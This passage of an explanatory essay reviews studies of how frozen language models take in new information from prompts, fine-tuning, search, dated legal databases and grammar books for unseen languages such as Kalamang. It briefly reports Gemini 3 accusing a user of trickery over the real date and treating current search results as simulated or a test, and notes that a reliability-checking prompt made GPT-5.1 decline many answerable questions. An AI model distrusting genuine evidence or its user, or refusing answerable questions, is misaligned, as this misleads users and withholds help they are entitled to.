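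In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use that map. They confirmed that the maps formed in four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. After the route, the prompt gave several pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "the second word is two squares below the first", and then a new word for the model to pair by the same rule. Each condition used 1,000 random arrangements of words, so the models couldn't have learned the layout in training.

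On the 4-by-4 grid, the models got about 40% right, not much better than guessing. When the rule was "one square below", a model could score 33% by naming any word that had appeared next to the query word on the route. When the rule was "two squares below", the six example pairs used up twelve of the sixteen words, so a model with no knowledge of the grid could also score 33% by picking at random from the three words left besides the query word.

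The models could generally work out the rule when given the layout, and some scored above 75% with each word's coordinates written in the prompt. They also had internal maps of the layout, but couldn't use them. In a simpler test, models reliably named a neighbouring word when they continued the route directly. They did much worse when the route was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply, only a few formatting tokens later, even though their internal maps were just as accurate. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports a similar split. An inactive record of the current task persists through the prompt, but the form that can make the model perform the task appears only at certain tokens.

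Four models that write out their reasoning before answering, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5, often did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models scored close to 100% when the prompt listed the coordinates. Telling the models the grid's size and the type of rule helped, but didn't make them perfect. All four models are from 2025, and current ones may well do better. Even so, the results suggest that a frozen model will get more from a manual that states how a system works than from logs from which it could in principle work this out.

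### The same information through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning puts new information into the weights instead of the prompt, but the two methods are similar in one sense. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that one can express the effect of a prompt on a transformer as a temporary change to its weights. When the prompt was a series of input-output pairs, this implicit change reduced errors much as training on the same pairs did, and it pointed in nearly the same direction as the change from training.

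When facts are stated in ordinary sentences, putting them in the prompt and fine-tuning on them give different results. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry et al., 2025) compared the two methods in Gemini 1.5 Flash, using the same information for both. One dataset described fictional celebrities. For one group of celebrities, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of…". For a second group, some sentences put the name first and others put it last. The model was then given the description of someone in the first group and asked for the name. With the whole dataset in its prompt, it scored close to 100%. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, worse than random guessing, because it always preferred names that had come up as answers during training.

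A larger dataset used 110 real categories of animals and objects, with the nouns, verbs and adjectives replaced by nonsense words so that pretraining could not help. For example, given that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, the model had to conclude that gruds are rony. Learning from the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning, particularly for reversed statements and chains of inference like this one. Neither method did well when the only fact given about a category was which larger category it belonged to. Fine-tuning did get some reversals right on this dataset, perhaps because other facts in it pointed to the same answers.

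Prompting and fine-tuning can be combined. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the data in its prompt and write out what followed from it, then added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model often did better than the model that had the data in its prompt. Prompting also has drawbacks. For the largest datasets, they had to leave out seven-eighths of the documents because performance fell as the prompt grew. They tested only one model, which is now old, but other work has found that several models have difficulty with reversals, such as inferring "B is A" after fine-tuning on "A is B".

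Fine-tuning can fail even without a reversal. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught a small model 1,000 invented capitals, each as a plain statement. They taught a second copy the same statements, but first trained it on facts about other countries in five formats. The table shows the share of capitals each model produced correctly.

| Wording of the request | Plain statements only | Earlier practice with five formats |
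|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

None of the last three wordings appeared in either model's training. The score for the third wording stayed at exactly zero even with four times as much training on the plain statements. The practice helped even when its facts were about currencies, so the model learned a way of retrieving facts that transferred to other subjects. A commercial model has seen far more formats than this one and should be less brittle, but the table still shows that testing a fine-tuned model with questions phrased like its training data can be misleading.

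So far the prompt looks like the better route, but these tests mostly required drawing conclusions from stated facts, which is different from learning an unfamiliar pattern from many examples. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, invented small formal languages whose grammars generate strings of digits, letters or rare tokens. They tested whether 18 open models gave valid strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

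With 512 examples, fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. Fine-tuning still did better in most models when both methods had the same number of examples, although prompting came close in Mistral-7B and two others. Ghosh and colleagues then changed the grammar one rule at a time, and both methods did well only on the version nearest to the original. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the scores may understate what current models can learn from a prompt. They also provide little evidence about models that reason step by step, since Ghosh and colleagues measured only the probability of each string.

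The choice of symbols mattered more than the choice of grammar. Models learned least from the prompt when the language used tokens that had barely appeared in pretraining, even though the rules were the same. Fine-tuning was affected much less. But a frozen model can't be fine-tuned, and nearly all the words in an unseen language are unfamiliar to it, even with a grammar book in the prompt.

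## Does giving a model new documents make up for what it never learned?

In most of the experiments on learning from a prompt, the researchers supplied the right text. In everyday use, the model or the software around it has to find that text among millions of pages, and the search can fail at several points.

### Five steps from question to answer

Suppose the shopkeeper asks how the council voted on the tram line last Tuesday, and the model can search the web. A correct answer takes five steps:

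1. The model has to search at all, instead of answering from its weights.
2. It has to write a query that leads to the right page.
3. The search engine has to rank the newspaper's report high enough for the model to open it.
4. The model has to read the report correctly, taking the final count of 31 to 20 and not the count on some amendment.
5. It has to use what the report says even if its weights favour something else, such as that the plan is still out for consultation.

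Some invented success rates show how the losses add up. Say the model searches when it should 95% of the time, the query is good 90% of the time, the ranking is good 90% of the time, and reading and trusting the report together go right 85% of the time. Each rate counts only the cases where the earlier steps worked, so the chance of a right answer is the product:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.65

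About one answer in three is wrong, although no single rate is below 85%. Perfect reading and trusting would raise the share of correct answers only to 77%.

Searching again improves an agent's chances. In the same figures, a single search gets both the query and the ranking right 81% of the time. If a second attempt has the same chance of success and fails for unrelated reasons, at least one of the two succeeds about 96% of the time, and the total rises to 0.78. Several agents searching at once gain in the same way. But extra attempts can't help a model that never searches, and they help less when the same outdated assumption spoils every query.

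### Deciding to search

Software can search before every answer or only when the model seems unsure. Searching every time wastes lookups on questions the model can already answer, such as many about Napoleon. A common sign of uncertainty is a low probability for the answer the model is about to give. This check easily misses outdated facts, because a model trained on thousands of articles naming a minister will still give that name a high probability after the minister leaves office.

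Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for a better signal inside the model. They took 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners from Wikidata, a public database that records when each holder started and finished. For each of six models, they marked whether each answer had changed between the model's cutoff and April 2026. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state, to predict whether the answer had changed.

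AUROC measures the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen changed fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. On facts absent from its own training, the probe reached between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the model. Eleven methods based on confidence, correctness or consistency averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, which makes them almost useless for this purpose. These figures cover only questions about years after each model's cutoff. With earlier years included, the probe scored above 0.94, but it could have scored well just by noticing which year the question mentioned.

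The internal state probably reflects how old the model's information is, since it can't contain news from after training. When a new person took over a post between two models' cutoffs, the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score on the same questions at least 97.5% of the time. The probe also worked best on facts that training text often mentions with a date.

A rival method needs no access to the model's insides. It estimates the chance that a fact has changed from how often it changed before:

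s = 1 − exp(−ρ · t)

Here ρ is the number of past changes per year and t is the time in years since the cutoff. A club that has replaced its coach every two years has a ρ of 0.5, so the chance that it has a new coach two years after the cutoff is 63%. For an office that has changed hands every eight years, the chance of a new holder after the same two years is 22%. On facts with at least one earlier change, this formula scored 0.71 and the probe scored 0.905.

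Elbadry and colleagues also simulated a system that could check only 20% of the questions. The probe caught 63% of the outdated answers, the formula 49%, and the model's uncertainty about its first token 45%. Outsiders can't run such a probe on a company's closed models, and the largest model tested here had nine billion parameters. But anyone can apply the formula's logic by looking up facts that tend to change.

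### Search software ages too

The system often has a second frozen neural network, called a dense retriever, which is usually much smaller than the language model. It produces the lists of numbers that the system compares to find documents.

Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, describe two ways a retriever can become outdated. Words change meaning, as "corona" did in 2020, and the facts behind a phrase change too. A retriever trained in 2018 places the query "current US president" close to pages about Donald Trump, and would still have done so in 2022, when Joe Biden was president.

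Keyword search is a useful comparison because it has no neural network to go out of date. The standard formula, BM25, scores a document by how often it contains the words of the query and gives rare words more weight. *ECtHR-PCR* (2024) tested BM25 and dense retrievers, which use neural networks, on finding relevant earlier judgments of the European Court of Human Rights for cases from 2018 to 2022. The dense retrievers' performance declined more than BM25's in the later years. Most judgments cited in the earlier cases were in the retrievers' training data, but later cases cited more judgments that were not.

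A falling score doesn't always mean that the retriever is out of date, though. *TempEL* (2023) tested how well a fixed retriever matched names in a text to the right Wikipedia entries, and the retriever did steadily worse on later copies of Wikipedia. The researchers suspect that as Wikipedia grows, more of its entries resemble one another, which makes the right one harder to pick out, even for a newly trained retriever.

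Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Still Fresh?*, found much less damage in a fast-changing field. From a test called FreshStack, they took 203 questions from programmers about LangChain, a toolkit for building software on top of language models. They searched October 2024 and October 2025 copies of ten related collections of documentation and code. LangChain's own collection lost two-thirds of its documents between those dates, but the later copies of the ten collections together still contained everything needed to answer 202 of the questions, partly because rival projects such as LlamaIndex had come to cover the same topics.

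The table shows how well the first ten results covered the facts each answer needed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Search method | October 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 0.228 | 0.187 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.503 | 0.480 |
| E5 Mistral, 7 billion | 0.464 | 0.434 |
| Stella, 400 million | 0.386 | 0.388 |

Keyword search (BM25) lost 18% of its score, while the best dense retriever lost 5%. BM25 has no trained knowledge to go out of date, so the documents must have become harder to search, and this affected the neural systems less.

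That result is encouraging for old questions asked over new documents. It is weaker evidence about new questions, because Kuissi and colleagues used the same questions from 2023 and 2024 on both copies. The court cases are closer to what happens when people start asking about things the retriever wasn't trained on, and the dense systems did worse on them.

A stale retriever is easier to fix than a stale language model. Shah and colleagues recommend combining keyword and dense search, so that a name too new for the neural network can still match by its spelling. Developers can also retrain the retriever on a mixture of new and old examples. The retrained retriever produces different lists of numbers, so every stored document needs processing again unless the software adjusts each new query to fit the old index.

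### Reading the right article

Even with perfect search, an old model can answer wrongly if it is worse at reading new articles. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) provides some evidence that old models are worse at this, using Daily Oracle, a set of 31,510 questions generated from news published between January 2020 and December 2024. Language models wrote the questions from six articles a day by five American outlets and phrased them as forecasts. For example, one asks what the starting price of Google's Pixel 8a will be as of May 2024. Just over half are yes-or-no questions, and the rest offer four options.

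Dai and colleagues tested the models in three settings. In the closed-book setting, eight models answered from their weights alone. Between the start and end of the period, their average accuracy fell from 64.68% to 50.74% on the yes-or-no questions, a relative drop of 21.55%, and from 58.30% to 51.69% on the four-option questions, a relative drop of 11.33%. The final yes-or-no accuracy was close to chance, partly because two Mistral models often declined to answer, which counted as wrong. GPT-4's accuracy on the four-option questions fell by about 4% per year before its cutoff and by 18.5% per year after it.

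In the retrieval setting, BM25 selected the five most relevant articles from an archive, and up to 512 words of each went into the prompt. The archive always ended at least a day before the article each question was based on, so the models got background on the event but not the answer. Mixtral-8x7B did better with a fresher archive. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with an archive that ended before the model's training cutoff than with no archive. Accuracy declined over the years however fresh the archive was.

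In the last setting, the models got the gold document, the article that contains the answer. Accuracy rose to around 90%, but most models were still less accurate on later articles. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations are outdated and that developers need to keep pretraining them. If so, better search won't make up for outdated weights, because they limit how well a model understands even the right article.

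There may be other explanations for a lower score on events after the cutoff, however. A model given an article about a 2020 event may also have learned about that event in training, so its memory can correct a misreading. Suppose it reads 88% of articles correctly and its memory corrects half of its errors on old events. It then scores 94% on old events and 88% on events after its cutoff, even though it reads both equally well.

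The questions may also have changed. Dai and colleagues produced them with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 until September 2024, and with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o after that. Another change may have come in September 2021, when closed-book accuracy began to fall faster in all the models, although their training cutoffs ranged from 2021 to 2024. Dai and colleagues suggest that training collections contain too much text from before that date. But September 2021 is also the cutoff of GPT-3.5, which summarised the articles and checked the questions, and a change in the questions would affect every model at once. Dai and colleagues also warn that an outdated question-writer could bias the test.

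All the models are now old. The newest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2, have cutoffs in 2024, and most of the others are small. Lazaridou and colleagues' model read later news with no loss in performance, but it was only a year out of date.

Nobody seems to have repeated the gold-document test on models from 2026. The closest study is *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, November 2026), which has 3,629 questions about dated events. A language model wrote a short news-style passage supporting the correct answer to each question, and the prompt let the models use both the passage and their own memory. All the events in the last column took place after the models' cutoffs, between November 2024 and April 2026.

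| Model | Accuracy on events before the cutoff | Accuracy on events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.3% | 86.9% |
| o4-mini | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.4% | 82.7% |

Three of the five models did better on the newer events. GPT-5.1, which could answer the most older questions without a passage (about 78%), declined the most, while DeepSeek-V3, which could answer the fewest (41%), improved the most. We would expect this pattern if remembering older events had been making up for misreadings and the models' reading ability had not declined. Five models are too few to settle the matter, and the passages may have been unusually easy because a language model wrote them in one uniform style, whereas real news picks up new names and phrases over time. Still, these results don't show the general decline found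 in Daily Oracle.

### Text that has moved away from the training version

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, measured distance from the training data without relying on dates. They took six standard reading tests that use Wikipedia passages and collected human-edited versions of those passages from Wikipedia's page histories. They checked that the answers still held and measured how similar each version was to the text on the same subject in a model's training data. This required models with public training data, so they used eight small ones with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They dropped every question that a model could answer without the passage.

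Accuracy fell as the passages became less similar to the models' training text. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 got 71.1% right on the most similar passages and 12.5% on the least similar. Across all the tests and models, accuracy fell by an average of about 6.6 points for each 0.1 drop in similarity (on a scale with a maximum of 1), though this varied a great deal. People who answered a sample of the same questions showed no consistent decline, so the edits hadn't made the passages unreadable. Telling the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

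Some effect is expected because excess loss is higher on distant text, but a score of 12.5% is odd because guessing on yes-or-no questions gives 50%. The score is probably so low because Wu and colleagues kept only the questions that a model got wrong on its own, so a model that ignored the passage and repeated its first answer would score close to zero. The 12.5% therefore looks more like the result of answering from the weights despite the passage than of poor reading. The effect was much weaker on HotpotQA, where the answer requires combining several facts, than on tests where the answer is a phrase in the passage. That is encouraging for larger models, but nobody can test them in this way until their developers publish the training data.

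### When the document and the weights disagree

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between a supplied document and what the model learned in training. With a frozen model, this happens whenever a document reports a fact that has changed since the training cutoff. Whether the model follows the document depends a good deal on whether it already learned an answer.

Lai and Huang tested this with a second set of passages that supported a false answer. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 42.7% of events before its cutoff and 92.0% of events after it. For o4-mini, the figures were 33.9% and 80.5%. So a frozen model readily accepts both true and false reports of new events, because it learned little that contradicts them. This makes supplying documents effective, but it also makes an old model more vulnerable to false reports about recent events than about older ones.

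A prompt that asks a model to check the passage first can make it perform worse. Lai and Huang told models to judge whether the passage was reliable and then either answer from it or decline. On events before the cutoff, o4-mini adopted false answers 87.0% of the time with this prompt, up from 33.9%. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer. The prompt also told the models to put the passage ahead of memory. When Lai and Huang separated the two instructions on the 902 newest questions, telling the models to prioritize the passage raised the adoption of false answers, and adding the check lowered it.

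Another prompt warned that the passage might mislead and told the model to put its own knowledge first. On older events, it restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers lost under the checking prompt. This instruction helps when the passage is false and the fact hasn't changed, but if the fact has changed, a model that puts its memory first would keep naming the old prime minister. The false passages in the FutureBench tests always contradicted something true, so the tests don't show how often this would happen.

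*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, reports experiments in which altered passages easily changed models' answers about facts that never change, but had less effect on their answers about facts that change regularly. This is a problem for a frozen model, because it needs documents most for those regularly changing facts.

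### The current date

A frozen model relying only on its weights is almost always wrong about today's date. In April 2025 a user posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* on Google's developer forum, after the model's reasoning had attributed dates from 2025 to a faulty computer clock. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 that November, a day before its release. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had training data only through 2024 and no internet connection. It rejected the date and accused Karpathy of trickery. Once it could look things up, it accepted the date and apologised.

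Giving a model search results doesn't always make up for what it never learned. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, February 2026) collects cases in which Gemini 3 Pro had current search results but treated them as fiction. Asked who led the US Department of War, it correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had included the idea that the news pages might be satire or from an alternate reality. In other cases, its reasoning described the results as simulated or included guesses that someone was testing the model.

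As in the plus-sign example, evidence changes the odds only when it fits one hypothesis better than another, so more search results may not help. Ten news pages dated 2026 would be very surprising if the year were 2024 and the pages were genuine, but they are what one would expect either in 2026 or in a simulation of 2026. Further pages barely shift the odds between those two. The harm seems modest in practice, because the right answer inside the supposed simulation is also the right answer outside it. jefftk says the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer but spent a lot of time and tokens on the way.

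Many developers write the date into the prompt. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that this changes the year a model states but has little effect on the tense it uses when writing about a given year. They told a small OLMo 2 model, trained to use a date in its instructions, that it was some year between 1900 and 2250. When they asked for the current year, it gave the one they had specified 94.6% of the time. They also gave it openings such as "In 2015 there" and looked for the year at which the most likely next word changed from "was" to "is" or "will". That year matched the specified one only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

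The model picks up its verb habits from an enormous number of sentences in pretraining and learns to state the date only afterwards. The switch moved to the right year 53.3% of the time in the largest Qwen 3.5 model tested, and less than 40% of the time in every other model. The experiments did not test whether these habits make answers wrong, but a model that states the correct date could still describe a past event as if it were yet to come.

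### Search agents and recent changes

An agent with a search tool has to complete all five steps, and its results also depend on how current the tool is. *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (Xian, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on completing the abstracts of scientific papers, using search tools limited to different dates. Performance varied with the tool's date, but a better choice of model and an instruction to reason explicitly reduced the effect.

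*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) is the clearest test on recent changes. It has 115 questions on German law whose answers depend on amendments made after November 1, 2024. In one, a tenant objects by email to an eviction notice in February 2025. The landlord replies that an objection needs a handwritten signature. That was the law until the end of 2024, but since January 2025 an email has been enough.

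The model answered with no tools, with optional web search, or with provisions from a database of German statutes that stores every version with its dates. In the last case, software identified the date in the question, removed every version not in force on that date, and found the most relevant provisions. The table shows the percentage of questions on which a model got full marks both for its legal conclusion and for applying the right version of the law.

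| Setting | ChatGPT-5.1, conclusion | ChatGPT-5.1, version | Claude Sonnet 3.7, conclusion | Claude Sonnet 3.7, version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 40% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| Web search | 47% | 17% | 63% | 56% |
| Database filtered by date | 83% | 75% | 87% | 70% |

Many of the questions have two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of them right. ChatGPT-5.1 did worse without tools, probably because the questions are built so that the old law gives the opposite answer. It also never declined to answer, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times.

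The version columns show that Claude applied the right version of the law about 79% as often with web search as with the filtered database, and ChatGPT-5.1 only 22% as often. Prior and colleagues let the models decide whether to search, so ChatGPT-5.1 may often have answered from its weights. It may also have found pages that still described the old law. When either model had the right provisions, it usually reached the right conclusion, but it got full marks for its reasoning only about half the time.

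The method of finding provisions mattered less than the date filter. Searching by lists of numbers and having the model choose sections from the statute's table of contents gave results that did not differ significantly, but removing the filter substantially reduced accuracy on a subset of the questions.

Web search is also biased towards the present because search engines favour recent pages. This helps with questions about a recent vote but hurts with questions about the rules that applied in 2009. Prior and colleagues wrote other questions about events governed by an older version of the law and tested newer models on them. With web search, answers to cases set before late October 2014 scored 0.20 to 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than answers to later cases. No other setting showed a significant gap.

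ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 are well behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which very likely search more often and more carefully. There seem to be few published scores for the newer models on facts from after their training cutoffs, so it is hard to say how far they have closed the gap between searching the web and being given the right page.

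## Can a model read a language it has never seen?

The tests on news and law gave models new facts in languages well covered by their training data. A language missing from that data is harder because the model has learned neither its vocabulary nor its grammar. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether a prompt can supply both by giving a model a word list, a grammar book or some translated sentences and asking it to translate.

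### A language with fewer than 200 speakers

A large model's training data probably includes most languages that have much text on the web, and nobody outside the developer can check how much of each it contains. If a model translates Icelandic well after reading an Icelandic grammar, it may have known Icelandic already. Researchers therefore look for languages that hardly anyone writes. NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT* counts more than 1,500 languages with usable data on the web, out of about 7,000, which leaves about 5,500 candidates.

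Kalamang, an endangered language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and isn't closely related to any widely spoken language. According to Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation*, Google pointed out when it released Gemini 1.5 Pro that a model has almost no Kalamang in its weights and so must rely on its prompt.

Kalamang is also unusually well documented, because the linguist Eline Visser published a grammar of more than 500 pages in 2022 and compiled a dictionary. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, including Visser, 2024) uses this work as the basis for a test, with the Kalamang community's permission. A model gets the grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and has to translate 100 short sentences, half into English and half into Kalamang.

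Most models of the time couldn't hold the whole book, so the team prepared shorter extracts, which *Cartridges* (2025) puts at about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. They also used software to pick out passages that resembled the sentence to translate. Garrett Tanzer, the first author, took the test too. He read the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated over several weeks with access to the example sentences and the internet.

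Tanzer and colleagues scored the translations with chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with a reference. The best model scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. Tanzer's own translations scored 51.6 and 57.0.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, released early in 2024, had a context window of a million tokens, enough to hold the entire book. Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) report in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* that it scored 59.1 translating into Kalamang, about two points above Tanzer. They got 59.0 when they repeated the experiment, and 56.6 with GPT-4.1. The lead over Tanzer is too small to show that the model was better, since the test has only 50 sentences in each direction and the uncertainty on a similar GPT-4.1 score was about three points. Still, the model had caught up with someone who had spent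 weeks on the task.

Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, also cited a rating of 4.36 out of 6 for Gemini's translations into English, according to Computer Weekly. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2025) note in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that a weakness in such ratings is that the rater was the human learner himself, who wasn't fluent and was also judging his own translations.

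### What chrF hides

Maja Popović introduced chrF in 2015. It ignores spaces and takes every run of one to six characters in the model's translation and in the reference. P is the share of the model's runs that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's runs that occur in the model's translation, each averaged over the six lengths. Then

chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

so R counts for more than P. For the reference "the dog ate the fish", the formula gives:

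| Translation | chrF |
|---|---|
| the dog ate the fish | 100 |
| the fish ate the dog | 75 |
| a hound devoured a fish | 18 |

The second translation reverses the meaning but uses exactly the same letters and most of the same short runs of letters. The third is nearly right but shares little except "fish". Researchers use chrF anyway because it needs no language-specific software and gives partial credit for a correct word with a wrong ending.

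Scores in two different languages aren't comparable either. Tanzer scored higher translating into Kalamang than into English, probably because an English sentence has many acceptable wordings and the reference contains only one, whereas a learner writing Kalamang from a word list tends to pick the same few words as the reference. His scores don't show that he wrote Kalamang better than he read it. Zero also isn't the baseline for having no knowledge of the language, since GPT-4.1 scored 17.4 on Kalamang with no materials.

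### Explanations or examples?

A grammar book contains explanations, such as a paragraph on how verbs change with the subject, and hundreds of example sentences with translations. To find out which of these the models were using, Aycock and colleagues separated the two by hand in the Kalamang book and gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one part or the other. They scored the results with chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts matching words and word pairs, so their figures are lower than Tanzer's and not directly comparable.

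| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Into English | Into Kalamang |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 27.5 | 22.6 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 34.7 | 30.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples take up less than a fifth of the book, yet the model translated into English as well with them alone as with the whole book. It scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book when translating into Kalamang, but that lead shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues laid out the examples so that a word-by-word gloss and a translation followed each Kalamang sentence.

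The explanations on their own did beat an empty prompt by a wide margin, which looks like evidence of learning from grammar. But they also mention many Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues worked out, for each prompt, what percentage of the distinct words in the test sentences appeared somewhere in it, and fitted a straight line:

chrF++ ≈ 0.37 × (percentage of words covered) + 14.4

On this line, a prompt that covers half the words scores about 33, whatever else it contains. Every prompt tested for translation into Kalamang fell close to the line, and a similar line fitted translation into English. The explanations therefore seem to have helped mainly by mentioning vocabulary.

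The book helped more with tasks about grammar itself. One task was to label each part of a Kalamang word with its meaning or function. With the examples and a structured list of the language's features (word order, tenses, cases and so on), the model labelled 46.1% correctly, against 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone. The form of the grammatical information apparently matters. Visser wrote the book as a reference for linguists, not as a course for learners.

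The finding holds for other languages. Shaw and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Hus and Anastasopoulos that tested GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages. In all but three cases, the model translated better from the dictionary and example sentences than from the full book.

Shaw and colleagues worked on Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in and around north-eastern Nigeria but very little text online. They scanned a 373-page printed grammar that had never been digitised. They then wrote new test sentences of the sort people need in daily life or humanitarian work, and had native speakers translate them. GPT-4.1 translated the same sentences using a dictionary plus either the full grammar or only its example sentences.

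Native speakers compared the model's Kanuri with a native speaker's version of the same sentence, without being told which was which, and chose the more natural one. Other Kanuri speakers translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer in meaning to the original. A score of 100% below would mean that the judges couldn't tell the model's Kanuri from a native speaker's.

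| Source of the Kanuri translation | chrF | Naturalness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the full grammar | 17.7 | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with the example sentences | 19.2 | 15% | 29% |
| Human linguist with the full grammar | 19.3 | 12% | 27% |

The results above are for everyday sentences. On humanitarian sentences, the model's scores reached 35% for meaning with either set of materials and stayed below 10% for naturalness. The explanations again did not help, though most of the differences are within the margin of error.

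The chrF scores are also far below the 58.2 that GPT-4.1 got on Kalamang with the book and the sentences together. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the test sentences. The Kalamang sentences are short and resemble the ones in the book, while the Kanuri sentences are longer and cover subjects including medical research. The linguist, who worked through the grammar section by section, did no better than the model did from examples. So part of the limit may be how much anyone can learn from a grammar book in a short time, rather than how a model reads it.

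### A test that copying can't pass

In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) raise two objections to the Kalamang work. They argue that cutting every example out of a grammar leaves a damaged text that may confuse a model, and that nobody knows what a model has already learned about a supposedly unseen language or its neighbours. A sample output in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), an earlier version of Aycock and colleagues' paper, illustrates the second objection. Gemini translated the personal name Camat as "District Officer", the word's meaning in Indonesian.

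Marmonier and colleagues therefore made new languages by enciphering French and Latin. Their cipher replaces each letter with one or two others, which keeps the grammar but makes the words unrecognisable. In one of these languages, "horse" (French *cheval*) is *jeugzorc*. The usual plural ending is *çà*, but nouns like this one change their ending instead, as *cheval* becomes *chevaux*. The correct plural is therefore *jeugzorvàt*, and a model that adds the usual ending to get *jeugzorcçà* receives no marks.

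The model, GPT-4o-mini, always got the dictionary entries it needed. Sometimes it also got the translated examples from the relevant part of the grammar, and sometimes it got both the examples and the rules from that part. Most of the test words appeared nowhere in the grammar, so the model had to apply the rule instead of copying the right form from an example.

The table shows the percentage of phrases the model translated into the new language with every letter correct, when it could reason before answering.

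| Grammar point | Dictionary | Dictionary and examples | Dictionary and grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 0 | 15 | 66 |
| Plural nouns with masculine adjectives | 0 | 2.5 | 31 |
| Plural nouns with feminine adjectives | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Verb forms | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| All 14 points, average | 0 | 1.8 | 9.5 |

The rise from 15% to 66% clearly shows that the model learned something from an explanation, but this ability is very limited. Feminine adjectives need one extra step because the dictionary lists the masculine form, and that step cut the score from 31% to 3%. Eight of the 14 points combined several rules or came from Latin, and the model scored 2% or less on each of them.

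The two experiments answer different questions, so both results can be right:

| | Aycock and colleagues | Marmonier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Kalamang, with a real grammar book | Enciphered French and Latin, with adapted grammars |
| Comparison | Explanations with the examples cut out, against examples | Examples, against the same examples with their explanations |
| Vocabulary | Only what the prompt happens to contain | Every word supplied |
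| Score | Overlap with the reference | Exact match |

A grammar rule is valuable when the dictionary is complete and one wrong ending means zero marks. Knowing the words matters far more when half of them are missing from the dictionary, and a wrong ending barely lowers the chrF++ score. The Kalamang test is closer to what happens in practice when a frozen model is given a new language.

Marmonier and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on step-by-step solutions in thousands of other enciphered versions of French. Its average score with grammar rose from 9.5% to 62.9%, and it scored 80% or more on even the hardest French rules. On Latin, which they had left out of the training, the model still scored near zero when translating into the new language, and its accuracy when translating into English fell from about 10% to 1%. The training made the model much better at applying French-style rules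 to unfamiliar words, but no better at applying unfamiliar rules.

### Ten disguised languages

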